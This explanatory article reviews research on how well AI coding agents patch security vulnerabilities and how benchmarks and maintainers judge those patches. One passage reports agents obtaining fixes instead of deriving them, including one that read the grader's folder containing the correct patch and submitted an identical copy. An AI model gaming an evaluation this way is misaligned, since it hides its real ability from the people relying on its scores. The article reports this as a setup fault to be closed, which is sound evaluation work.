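A sanitizer can't detect every kind of vulnerability. The flaw in the file server never causes a crash, because the server is working normally when it sends the account list. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also covered such flaws, using 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent wrote an exploit, a second patched the program until the exploit failed, and the first then looked for another exploit. It found one in 41% of runs. The true share of incomplete patches was probably higher, since the attacking agent had limited time and could miss working exploits.

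The maintainers' fix is also an imperfect standard. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, fixed a flaw much like the one in the file server. Their check required the path of each unpacked file to begin with the path of the destination folder. On the file server, the same check would require a path to begin with `/srv/shared`. A customer could still ask for `../shared-old/payroll.pdf`, because `/srv/shared-old` also begins with `/srv/shared`. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the check.

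Iranmanesh and colleagues collected exploits that still worked after the official fixes and tried them on patches that Claude Code had written in a single pass. The patches blocked 42.1% of these exploits, but let through about a fifth of the exploits that the official fixes did stop. An AI-written patch can therefore be better than the official fix against some exploits and worse against others, and grading that assumes the official fix is perfect can't show this.

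### Tests from the maintainers

When developers fix a bug, they often add tests to check that the bug stays fixed and the program still works as intended. A team at Northwestern University used these *maintainer tests* to grade patches for 112 older bugs in 84 C, C++, Go and Rust projects. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) illustrates the method with a bug in PHP, a language widely used for websites.

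PHP's `range()` function makes a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed PHP because the function wrongly treated its inputs as text. One possible patch raises an error unless both inputs are text. It stops the crash and passes all of PHP's existing tests, but it breaks the legitimate call `range(9.9, '0')`, where PHP is supposed to convert the `'0'` to a number. Only a test that PHP's developers had added for this case catches the problem.

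Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs and passed the maintainers' tests for 60.7%. Of the 101 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed the maintainers' tests. The projects' older tests were little help in finding these faulty patches, since 94.6% of the model's patches passed those tests.

A failed maintainer test doesn't necessarily mean an attacker can still get in. The 33 patches may include some that left the flaw open, some that broke a legitimate feature, and perhaps some good fixes that the maintainers' test didn't allow for. Le and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can be too narrow or incomplete. They also left out every bug whose fix came without tests, so their sample probably favours well-run projects.

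### What the agent knows about the project

Le and colleagues also varied the setup while keeping the model and the bugs the same. In one comparison, they told the agent how to build and test each program. With these instructions, the agent stopped 92% of the C and C++ crashes, up from 72%. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where nearly every project uses the same standard commands.

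The 20-point gain is five of 25 bugs in a single run, so luck may account for part of it. Still, it supports Trail of Bits' objection to the 1Password mode that barred agents from building or running anything. Three of 1Password's six programs are mainly C or C++. But in the Northwestern study, the instructions raised the pass rate on maintainer tests by only eight points, from seven bugs to nine. Letting agents test their work may do more to stop known attacks than to produce clean fixes.

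A proof of concept also helped only with the Go bugs. For those, it was a short, readable program, and giving it to the agent raised the share of crashes stopped from 69% to 95%, but the pass rate on maintainer tests only from 42% to 48%. For C and C++, the proof of concept was usually a file of raw data, and adding it changed neither figure. The agents already had a crash report for those bugs, so the file added little new information.

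Some agents found the answer instead of working it out. Le and colleagues reproduced three ways in which this can happen:

- **Web search:** An agent with web access retrieved the official fix within its first four actions. It later cited the page in its report.
- **Project history:** Another agent had the project's full record of past changes. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related bug, so the agent looked up that fix and copied its approach almost line for line.
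- **The grader's files:** A third could read the folder that the grader used, which contained the correct patch. Its own patch was identical.

A good developer would search the history, so the fault was in the setup. For their main experiments, the researchers deleted the history and blocked internet access. Turning off web search alone isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands can download the fix directly. 1Password's cheat check works only if it detects every way an agent could obtain the fix.

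Other faults in the setup made agents look worse. Before each command, Claude Code sent a safety query to a second model that the researchers hadn't connected, and each query took about two minutes to time out. Fifteen commands would have used up the 30-minute limit, and the result would have looked like a failure by the main model.

In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) uses these findings to suggest questions for companies that sell patching tools: whether the score includes maintainer tests, whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history, what the prompt said about building and testing, and how the company counted timeouts.

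### When the tests are too strict

A grader that runs tests can still fail a correct patch. In one of the Northwestern runs, an agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and then improved an existing test to cover it. The maintainers had changed the same test, so when the grader tried to add their version, the edits conflicted and the grader recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The researchers fixed this by restoring the original test files before grading.

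CVE-Bench, the small benchmark whose author, Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, had to correct five tests, shows another way a good patch can be rejected. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* describes how he gave five models 20 recent flaws in Python projects. He had planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many of the fixes had none, so he had a Claude model write the tests from the security advisory, the vulnerable code and the official fix. He accepted a test if it failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

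That procedure can't reveal a test that is too strict, because it tries only one good patch. Suppose a test for the file server expects the message "access denied". It would pass an official fix that prints those words but fail an equally safe patch that prints "file not found". Each model gained 3 to 7 points from the corrections, or two to four of its 60 attempts.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) used panels of AI agents to check the tests in *CWE-bench*, another recent benchmark with a confusingly similar name. The panels examined patches, and the researchers reviewed by hand the cases where the panel and the tests disagreed. This led them to add tests for incomplete repairs and replace others that assumed a fix would be built like their own. They use the AI judges only to improve the tests, and the final grade comes from running code. 1Password instead based its published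 rates on AI judges' grades.

### Why the halves don't match

1Password's graders found that 46.1% of patches closed the flaw, PatchBench's average is 45.3%, and the best model on CVE-Bench scored 50%. The studies differ in almost every respect, so these similar figures don't confirm a common failure rate.

In *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026), one of Google's Gemini Flash models wrote 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities, and 24.8% were fully correct. That is close to the 1Password study's other headline figure of 26.0% clean fixes.

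| Study | What the agent or model gets | Which bugs | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | Nine kinds of prompt, two with wrong instructions; no testing in a third of attempts | Six recent flaws with complicated fixes | AI graders find the flaw closed and no harmful change | 26.0% |
| PatchBench | Crash report, proof of concept, commands for testing | 213 memory errors with the cause outside the crash stack | No crashes, same output as the reference, unit tests pass | 45.3% on average, 59.2% at best |
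| Le and colleagues | Bug description and instructions for testing | 112 older bugs whose fixes came with tests | Maintainer tests pass | 60.7% for the newest model |
| CVE-Bench | An advisory, a description of the attack, or the location with a hint | 20 recent Python flaws with small fixes | Hidden security tests and existing tests pass | 50% at best |
| Al-Maamari | The vulnerable code and the type of flaw; no testing | 64 known Java flaws | Code compiles, exploit fails, existing tests pass | 24.8% |

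1Password's 46.1% includes fixes that change behaviour, which PatchBench would count as failures. It also covers attempts made with wrong instructions, which PatchBench didn't give. PatchBench's average depends on which agents the team chose. The three best solved about 58% of the tasks, while the weakest solved 30%.

Many of the failed attempts on CVE-Bench produced no patch. The best model, GPT-5.5, failed 30 of its 60 attempts, and in at least 16 of those it never changed any code. Gatti Pinheiro limited each attempt to 20 steps, and the model often used them all on reading and searching. A developer who gets no patch knows that the flaw is still there, so this failure is much less dangerous than a convincing patch that doesn't work.

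The patches in Al-Maamari's study failed differently. The model couldn't run anything, and 13.2% of its patches didn't compile, a mistake that an agent able to build the program would normally notice and correct. Only one of the 319 patches closed the flaw but broke an existing test, whereas a fifth of the patches in 1Password's study were behaviour-changing fixes.

PatchBench and the 1Password study both tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which makes it the closest comparison between them. It solved 56.8% of PatchBench's tasks at medium effort. 1Password ran it at high effort, but only 26.0% of the patches from the study's two models were clean. Wrong instructions can explain only a little of this difference, since the 1Password rate was only 31% when all the guidance was correct. The rest must come from differences in the bugs and graders and from the ban on testing in some attempts, but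 the published results don't show how much each contributed.

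## Whether newer models do better

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two models in the 1Password study, now have successors. Determining whether newer models write better patches requires testing old and new models on the same bugs. Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, did this with 63 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the challenge from 2023 to 2025 to get teams to build systems that find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted most of the flaws.

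### The same 63 flaws

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured how many of the 63 flaws an ordinary coding agent could fix. They ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and gave it the crash report and an input that triggered the crash. A patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's tests. Experts then read the patches that passed.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes the same test with ten newer combinations of agent and model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for the 2025 model.

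| | Passed the automatic checks | Correct | Passed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Best combinations (early 2026) | about 56 | about 45 | about 20% |

The 56 is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. If it is about right, a grader that relied on the automatic checks would have seen almost no progress. The newer models stopped only a few more crashes than the old one, but far more of their patches were correct.

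The comparison probably understates the improvement, since the 2025 model had three runs at each flaw and was credited if any succeeded, while the newer combinations had one run each. Choosing the best of the ten newer combinations favours one that got lucky, but even the weakest got about 36 flaws right. Memorised fixes are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because most of the flaws were invented for the competition and their details were not yet fully public.

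All ten combinations used models older than the two in the 1Password study, so the test shows that patching was improving before the study but not what has happened since.

The systems entered in the competition also submitted wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues put the share at 16% for Team Atlanta, which won, and 21% for Trail of Bits, which came second. A second simple agent, run for comparison with Claude Code, got 46% wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model criticise the patch before submission.

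Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches from its 2026 test by type of mistake. The most common, with 55 cases, was changing what the program did for legitimate users. Another 38 patches stopped the symptom without fixing the underlying flaw, and 28 added a check that was too weak.

In one task, based on the network-analysis tool Wireshark, the program used a length stated in a packet to size a memory operation. An attacker can write any length into a packet, but many agents' patches still relied on the stated length. In another, based on the Java logging library Log4j, text in a log message could make the program fetch data from an attacker's server. Many agents limited which protocols the lookups could use, but the correct fix was to turn the lookups off. 1Password saw the same pattern in the Spring AI patches, where the models escaped characters but kept the dangerous evaluator.

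### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

The security company Endor Labs has run one of the two models 1Password tested, and that model's successors, on the same set of 200 coding tasks. The tasks in this benchmark, the Agent Security League, come from real projects and have tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. Endor Labs reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 passed the security tests on 22.3% of tasks. In September, Compagna (2026) reported 20.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.1% with GPT-6 Astra.

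These percentages all match whole numbers of passes out of 179, so the company probably scored the same 179 tasks each time. That would be 40 passes for GPT-5.5, 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 61 for GPT-6 Astra. The drop from 40 to 36 could easily be chance, but the rise to 61 is unlikely to be.

GPT-6 Astra's code passed the functional tests on 82.1% of tasks. It therefore wrote code that worked but failed the security tests on at least 48% of the tasks.

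The program that runs the model also affects the results. Compagna (2026) measured 19.0% for Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code in June, with a record number of timeouts. The same model later reached 29% in Cursor, another coding agent. That ten-point difference is almost as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Team Atlanta found smaller effects, usually a few patches out of 63, but comparisons between model generations are still safest when the agent program stays the same.

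### Finding the flaw as well as fixing it

CWE-bench, from the company Collinear AI, tests newer models on a harder job. It is named after the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of flaw, such as "use after free". The November 2026 version has 250 tasks covering 185 of these types in eight programming languages.

The agent gets a real open-source project and a description of what the software does, who might attack it and what it has to protect. The description leaves out the type of flaw, its location and how many places need fixing. On the file server, the agent would have the code but no report from the researcher, so it would have to notice the unsafe function itself, protect every download handler, and keep legitimate downloads working.

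Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built each task from a project with a known CVE and injected new flaws, so a remembered fix isn't enough. Collinear AI (2026) describes a task from the first version of the benchmark about revoking the tokens that keep users logged in. Three of the four leading agents fixed the publicly documented problems but missed an injected one, and got no credit.

A patch passes only if it blocks all the exploits for the injected flaws and the software still passes its functionality tests. Each agent ran at high reasoning effort, with an hour per attempt and no internet access. If the model refused a task, for example because a safety filter blocked it, the attempt counted as a failure.

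### One attempt or four

Each agent tried every task four times. The benchmark reports two success rates:

- *pass@1* is the average share of attempts that pass, which is the chance of success on a single attempt.
- *pass@4* is the share of tasks on which at least one of the four attempts passes.

Suppose an agent tries four tasks four times each. It passes all four attempts on the first task, three on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth. Eight of its 16 attempts passed, so its pass@1 is 50%. It solved three of the four tasks at least once, so its pass@4 is 75%.

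The table shows six of the 11 agents.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. With a 67.1% chance of success on every task, it would have solved nearly 99%, but its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. It passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, some on 66, and none on 52. GPT-6 Astra was more consistent, passing all four attempts on 138 tasks and only some on 44, so retries helped it less.

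The 1Password averages don't show whether repeated attempts would eventually produce a good patch for each flaw. On CWE-bench, repeated attempts help the best model with about a quarter of the tasks, but it fails about a fifth of all tasks however many attempts it gets.

A maintainer choosing among four different patches doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the good ones. Team Atlanta gave GPT-5.3 Codex several agents' patches for the same flaw, all of which had passed the automatic checks, and asked it to pick the best. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent, and usually more often when some of the candidates were wrong. Three candidates were generally enough.

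Cheap models make this approach more attractive. Four attempts at a task with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $0.16, and at least one succeeds on 73.6% of tasks. A single attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 and succeeds on 67.1%. The saving would disappear if an engineer had to spend even a few minutes on each extra patch.

### Which flaws remain hard

All 11 agents failed on the same 20 of the 250 tasks. The three leading agents solved 226 between them, compared with 198 for Claude Opus 5.5 alone, so a team could gain more from trying different models than from running one model repeatedly.

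The best agent reached 79.5% on flaws in cryptography and the handling of secrets, but only 58.3% on trust boundaries and request handling. The second group includes flaws that let an attacker make a server fetch internal addresses. Roundcube's developers needed four rounds of fixes to close this kind of flaw. Authentication was almost as hard, at 59.8%. Agents may find such flaws difficult because they don't cause crashes. To fix them, an agent has to work out which requests the software should trust.

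Results also varied by language. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 75.0% of the C and C++ tasks on a single attempt, while no agent exceeded 58.6% on Python. The top agent differed between language groups, but some groups have fewer than 20 tasks, so one task can move a score by more than five points. The differences between the top models within a group are therefore much less certain than their overall scores.

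CWE-bench can't yet show progress over time. When Collinear AI launched it in September with 100 tasks covering 54 weakness types, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 47%. In *CWE-bench v2*, Gonzalez (2026) announced a new version in November with broader coverage and revised quality checks. The rise from 47% to 67% therefore compares different models on different tasks.

### Better patches from the same model

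A better process can also raise the success rate without a new model. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents investigate a flaw before anyone writes a patch. On the file server, one agent would trace how a customer's file name reaches the disk. Another would write an exploit and a test for it, and a third would list which requests to block and which must still work.

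A reviewing agent reruns the exploit and checks that the findings describe the same flaw. It has instructions not to treat agreement among agents as evidence. A different agent then writes a patch and tests it against the lists of good and bad requests. Another reviewer examines the result without seeing the reasoning behind it and sends it back if it finds a problem.

Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with two ordinary agents, Codex and OpenCode, running the same models. Their main test, PatchEval, has 230 known vulnerabilities in Go, Python and JavaScript. Agents get a written description of each flaw but no exploit, and their patches are graded with hidden tests.

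| Model | Better of the two ordinary agents | EviRepair | Extra flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.0% | 75.2% | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 73.0% | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.8% | 89.1% | 3 |

EviRepair's gain shrinks as the underlying model gets better. Stronger models may already do much of this investigation unprompted, or there may be little room to improve above 88%. EviRepair gained more on SEC-bench, between 6 and 17 points, but the PatchBench team found that this benchmark accepts many patches that only stop the crash.

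With GLM-5.2, replacing the group of investigating agents with a single agent lowered the score by 3.9 points, and doing the same for the patching stage lowered it by 5.2. Using one agent for the whole job lowered it by 12.2. Shi and colleagues think each stage catches mistakes that the other misses. The extra agents take more time and money.

EviRepair is less promising for flaws like those in the 1Password study. It fixed none of the PatchEval flaws that required changes to four or more files, and OpenCode did better on those that required three or more. There were only seven such flaws, but the weakness makes sense because EviRepair builds its plan around a single root cause and route of attack. All three systems did worse as the correct patch got longer, which supports 1Password's view that complex repairs are harder.

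### Why 67% and 26% don't measure progress

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of attempts on CWE-bench, while the older models in the 1Password study produced clean fixes in 26.0%. This gap can't be read simply as several months of progress, because too much else changed. CWE-bench agents had to find the flaw themselves, which makes the job harder, but they could always test their work, ran at high effort and received no false advice. 1Password also chose flaws for their complicated fixes and had models grade the patches.

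Running in OpenCode both times, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed 87.8% of the flaws in PatchEval but passed only 57.6% of attempts on CWE-bench. Differences between the benchmarks may help explain this 30-point gap. In PatchEval, the agent is told what the flaw is, has five hours instead of one, and works on public CVEs whose fixes the model may have seen in training.

Running 1Password's test on newer models would give a more direct answer. 1Password's October revision includes no results for later models, and nobody else seems to have published a rerun by early December. Repeating every combination for one new model would take 3,240 attempts and cost roughly $7,000 to $9,000 at the study's prices.

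Even then, a higher score would be hard to interpret, because a model trained since the six flaws became public may have seen the upstream fixes. A fairer test would use new flaws, chosen by the same criteria, for both the old and new models.

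## AI-written patches in real projects

A benchmark grader decides whether a patch is correct, but in a real project the maintainers decide whether to use it. Patch the Planet, which Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, provides a public record of maintainers' decisions.

An engineer from Trail of Bits typically spends a week on a project, directing agents that look for flaws and write patches. According to OpenAI, engineers reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and reassess severity before reporting anything, and the maintainers control what goes into the software. The results therefore show what agents can do under expert direction, unlike those of 1Password's experiment.

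In the first week, the programme covered 19 projects, including Python and the download tool cURL. Trail of Bits counted 51 issues (written reports of a problem) and 64 *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code). Maintainers had already *merged* 37 of the pull requests (accepted them into the software).

Not all of the 37 merged changes were AI-written security patches. A public list from Trail of Bits (2026) shows that maintainers wrote at least nine of them after receiving a report. Eight of the nine were for aiohttp, a Python networking library, whose maintainers finished all eight within hours. People who know their code well may need only a good report. Some of the other merged changes served other purposes, such as adding a security scanner to python.org's development process. The maintainers of the Go programming language asked for reports only, and all 18 they received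 were still open on June 22.

By early November, the programme had grown to 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* (2026). It had produced 679 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 472 and 207 were still open. Accepted and open patches account for the whole total, so it seems to leave out rejected patches, and 472 out of 679 is not an acceptance rate. The other 1,376 issues had no patch yet. An agent can write a candidate patch for a few dollars, so the main reason is probably a lack of people to check patches, although some maintainers also prefer to write their own.

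### What maintainers accepted

Trail of Bits reported in its September critique of 1Password that it had submitted 240 public pull requests by September 14, and that maintainers had decided on 186 of them.

| Outcome | Pull requests | Share of the 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with no security-related revision | 91 | 48.9% |
| Merged after a security-related revision | 33 | 17.7% |
| Merged, revisions unclear | 2 | 1.1% |
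| Closed because other work replaced it | 36 | 19.4% |
| Closed for reasons of policy, process, scope or maintenance | 14 | 7.5% |
| Closed as a duplicate | 3 | 1.6% |
| Closed on technical grounds | 4 | 2.2% |
| Closed for other or unclear reasons | 3 | 1.6% |

Maintainers merged 67.7% of the pull requests overall and explicitly rejected only four for technical faults. The number of faulty patches was almost certainly higher, because a maintainer who notices a mistake may write a better fix, and the original then counts as replaced rather than rejected.

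Maintainers also reject patches that work. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research group METR studied patches that agents had written for ordinary bugs between 2024 and 2025. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR cautions against treating this result as a basic limit on the agents' ability, partly because the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. In Patch the Planet, the 33 pull requests that needed a security-related revision were revised and merged.

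### Bugs found after merging

A maintainer can merge a patch that is wrong. To look for such mistakes, Trail of Bits went through about 33,500 later changes to the projects. When a change altered a file that a Patch the Planet patch had touched, the team checked whether it fixed something the patch had broken. Agents tried to demonstrate each suspected bug, and other agents and engineers challenged the results.

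Trail of Bits found at least ten bugs in how the software worked, four in building, testing or releasing it, and one that affected performance. That is about one bug for every eight merged pull requests, but it had not yet examined all of its patches. The method also finds only bugs that somebody has already fixed, and the oldest patches had been in use for about three months.

One of the bugs came from a pull request that maintainers merged in the first week. The library go-jose, which handles signed and encrypted messages, crashed on messages without a certain header. The patch stopped the crash, but programs could then decrypt messages whose key length didn't match their stated encryption method. The code had already lacked a check for this mismatch, but the crash had hidden the problem. A later pull request added the check.

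Another patch, for the cryptographic library Noble, saved the result of one step in a signing procedure so that a retry could reuse it. The patch didn't first check that the retry contained the same authenticated data as the original, so changed or outdated data could go undetected. The maintainer corrected this.

Trail of Bits, judging its own work, found no exploitable vulnerabilities among the bugs. But one patch let data bypass a check in a cryptographic library, and a stricter grader might have put it in 1Password's S4 class, for patches that close one flaw and add another.

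### Two faulty fixes for freenginx

Mierczuk and colleagues included a case study of two Patch the Planet patches in the August paper to show that their software could have caught problems before submission. One of the patches was for freenginx, a web server derived from the more widely used nginx.

freenginx lets site owners handle requests with code in the programming language Perl. That code can give the server a callback to run later. Perl keeps count of how many parts of a program are using each object and destroys the object when the count reaches zero. freenginx stored the callback without adding itself to the count, so Perl could destroy the callback before the server ran it, a use-after-free like the one in Chrome.

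An agent, directed by a Trail of Bits engineer, wrote a patch that kept the callback alive. The patch missed one of the three places with the flaw and introduced a new crash. If a request timed out before the callback ran, freenginx made the request unusable before releasing the callback. Releasing the callback could run more Perl code, which might try to use that request and crash the server process.

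The patch was still open on June 22. The maintainer later closed it and wrote a separate fix, which covered all three places but contained the same crash. flyingpenguin notes that a client could trigger the crash, presumably by letting a request time out. If the crash counts as a vulnerability, the maintainer's fix belongs in S4 and the agent's in S5, the class for patches that leave the old flaw open and add a new one.

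Trail of Bits accepts the paper's criticism of its patch. It adds that a person and an agent, working separately, made the same mistake, and that deciding which is more reliable would require measuring both under comparable conditions. The case also suggests caution about relying on expert review, because neither the engineer who directed the agent nor the maintainer, who presumably knew the code best, caught the crash.

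### How often people get fixes wrong

People also write faulty fixes, though 1Password didn't have people repair its six flaws for comparison. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) studied fixes for bugs in released versions of four operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong, depending on the system. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run, the figure was 39%. The freenginx crash also depended on the order of events, so 39% may be a fairer standard for bugs of that kind. But most of the bugs in the 2011 study were not security flaws.

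The 12.5% human failure rate from Trail of Bits' consulting work is specific to vulnerabilities. Developers' first fixes failed to fully resolve 283 of 2,265 flaws in 236 security assessments between 2024 and 2026 (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 14.5%). The true rate may be higher, because developers sometimes corrected a mistake after an informal conversation, before the official review. The measure also seems to count only flaws that stayed open as failures, and by that standard the freenginx maintainer's fix would have passed.

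Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found a much lower failure rate in public records. They collected 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches and examined the 1,646 that had more than one patch. The first fix was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of all 25,113) and introduced a new bug in 119 (0.5%).

Those shares are a minimum, because a bad fix counts only if somebody noticed it and the US National Vulnerability Database listed the correction under the same CVE. Copy Fail's faulty first fix wouldn't count, because the correction has its own CVE number, and neither would Roundcube's.

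One of the incomplete fixes was for XFS, a Linux file system. The code read a count from the disk, and an attacker could make that count large enough to break later arithmetic. A developer added a check that rejected any count above a maximum. But the code stored the count in a form that allowed negative numbers, so very large values became negative and passed the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. The first patch would have passed a test that tried only a moderately large count.

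In Trail of Bits' records, maintainers asked for a security-related revision in 33 of the 124 merged pull requests with a clear history, or 27%. That is about twice the 12.5% failure rate for developers' first fixes. The comparison is rough because some of the revisions extended a patch beyond the original problem, and because the developers were working on their own software while the agents and engineers were outsiders. It suggests that agents with expert help still need more correction than a project's own developers, but it can't show how much more.

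### The cost of a clean fix

In the 1Password study, a clean fix took about 3.8 attempts on average. That comes to $8.12 with ChatGPT 5.5, at $2.11 per attempt, and $10.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, at $2.81 per attempt.

The cost depends heavily on the bug. Trail of Bits reports that clean-fix rates in the study ranged from 3% on the hardest of the six flaws to 60% on the easiest. Every row of the table uses the same assumed cost per attempt. The last column is based on an assumed 20 minutes for an engineer who already understands the flaw to check each patch. The 17% row uses the share of robust fixes from 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page.

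| Condition | Share of good patches | Attempts per good patch | Model cost | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest flaw | 3% | 33 | $70–$94 | 11 hours |
| Robust fixes only | 17% | 5.9 | $12–$17 | 2 hours |
| Study average | 26% | 3.8 | $8–$11 | 77 minutes |
| Correct guidance | 31% | 3.2 | $7–$9 | 65 minutes |
| Easiest flaw | 60% | 1.7 | $3.50–$4.70 | 33 minutes |

The model costs little in every row except perhaps the first. The engineer's time costs much more, and without it nobody knows which patch is the good one.

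Even if judging a patch takes as much understanding as writing one, as Mierczuk and colleagues argue, that doesn't settle which method is faster. Let *U* be the time needed to understand the flaw, *W* the time to write and test a fix by hand, *C* the time to check one AI-written patch, and *p* the share of patches that are good:

time by hand = *U* + *W*

time with an agent = *U* + *C*/*p*

*U* appears in both lines, so it cancels out. The agent saves time if *C*/*p* is less than *W*. With 20-minute checks and the study's average rate, it saves time if the engineer would need more than 77 minutes to write and test the fix. For the hardest flaw, the threshold is 11 hours. This assumes that the reviewer recognises a good patch, but the freenginx case shows that a reviewer may not.

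Trail of Bits has reported how long people spend on a related task, *backporting*, which means adapting an existing fix to an older version of the software. Agents find the missing fixes, adapt and test them, and prepare the submission. Engineers then review the result. A simple backport takes about 30 minutes of human attention and a more complicated one about three hours. By October 29, the project had helped get fixes for 149 CVEs into older versions of the Linux kernel that are still in use.

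Checking a new patch probably takes longer than checking a backport, because a reviewer can compare a backport with a fix that the maintainers have already accepted. On September 18, one supported version of the kernel lacked fixes for 2,006 CVEs that a newer version already had. Agents may be most useful on work like this, where a good fix exists and nobody has had time to apply it.

### Running the patches before anyone reads them

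A team can reduce the number of patches that experts have to read by running them first, as Anthropic advised 1Password. How much reading this saves depends on the tests. On PatchBench, 45.3% of patches were good on average, so a reviewer who read everything would read 2.2 patches for each good one. Discarding patches that failed to stop the original crash would remove 31% of the bad ones and lower that number to 1.8. Discarding those that failed on any of the known crashing inputs would remove 62% of the bad ones and lower it to about 1.5.

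Running the patched program can therefore filter out most bad patches, but only if somebody finds other inputs that trigger the flaw. PatchBench used the correct fix to help choose those inputs, but a developer facing a new flaw doesn't have one. A second agent that keeps attacking the patch, like the one Iranmanesh and colleagues used, can find some of them.

Having a model review the patch is less reliable, particularly for finding new bugs. In the 1Password study, when models graded their own patches, their grades matched those of human reviewers 87.7% of the time on whether the original flaw was fixed, but only 70.5% of the time on whether the patch had introduced a new one. The 65.9% agreement that critics quote is how often the models and reviewers chose the same class out of five.

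Trail of Bits' post-patch-validation instructions turn the advice about execution into a procedure. The agent's test for the original bug must fail on the old code and pass on the new code, because a test that passes on both doesn't show that the patch fixed the bug. The agent also tries other routes to the bug, such as the cleanup after a request ends or another function that calls the faulty code. A test of the cleanup might have caught the freenginx crash. If the program doesn't build or a component is missing, the agent must record the result as inconclusive, since a broken test can look like a successful attack. Trail of Bits wrote these instructions after the Patch the Planet work described above, so the merge figures don't show whether the instructions help.

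Wheeler advises developers to distinguish simple flaws from complex ones. Many vulnerabilities can be fixed by changing only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and AI can be especially good at these once it is told what to fix. It is weakest where a fix depends on how a particular project works. Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write a lot of straightforward code but struggle with local context.

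A complex flaw can look simple at first. Qi and colleagues observe that vulnerability reports often describe only one route of attack, as in the file server example, so developers patch that one and discover the others later. Before giving an agent a flaw that looks simple, a developer should check which other parts of the program use the same faulty code.
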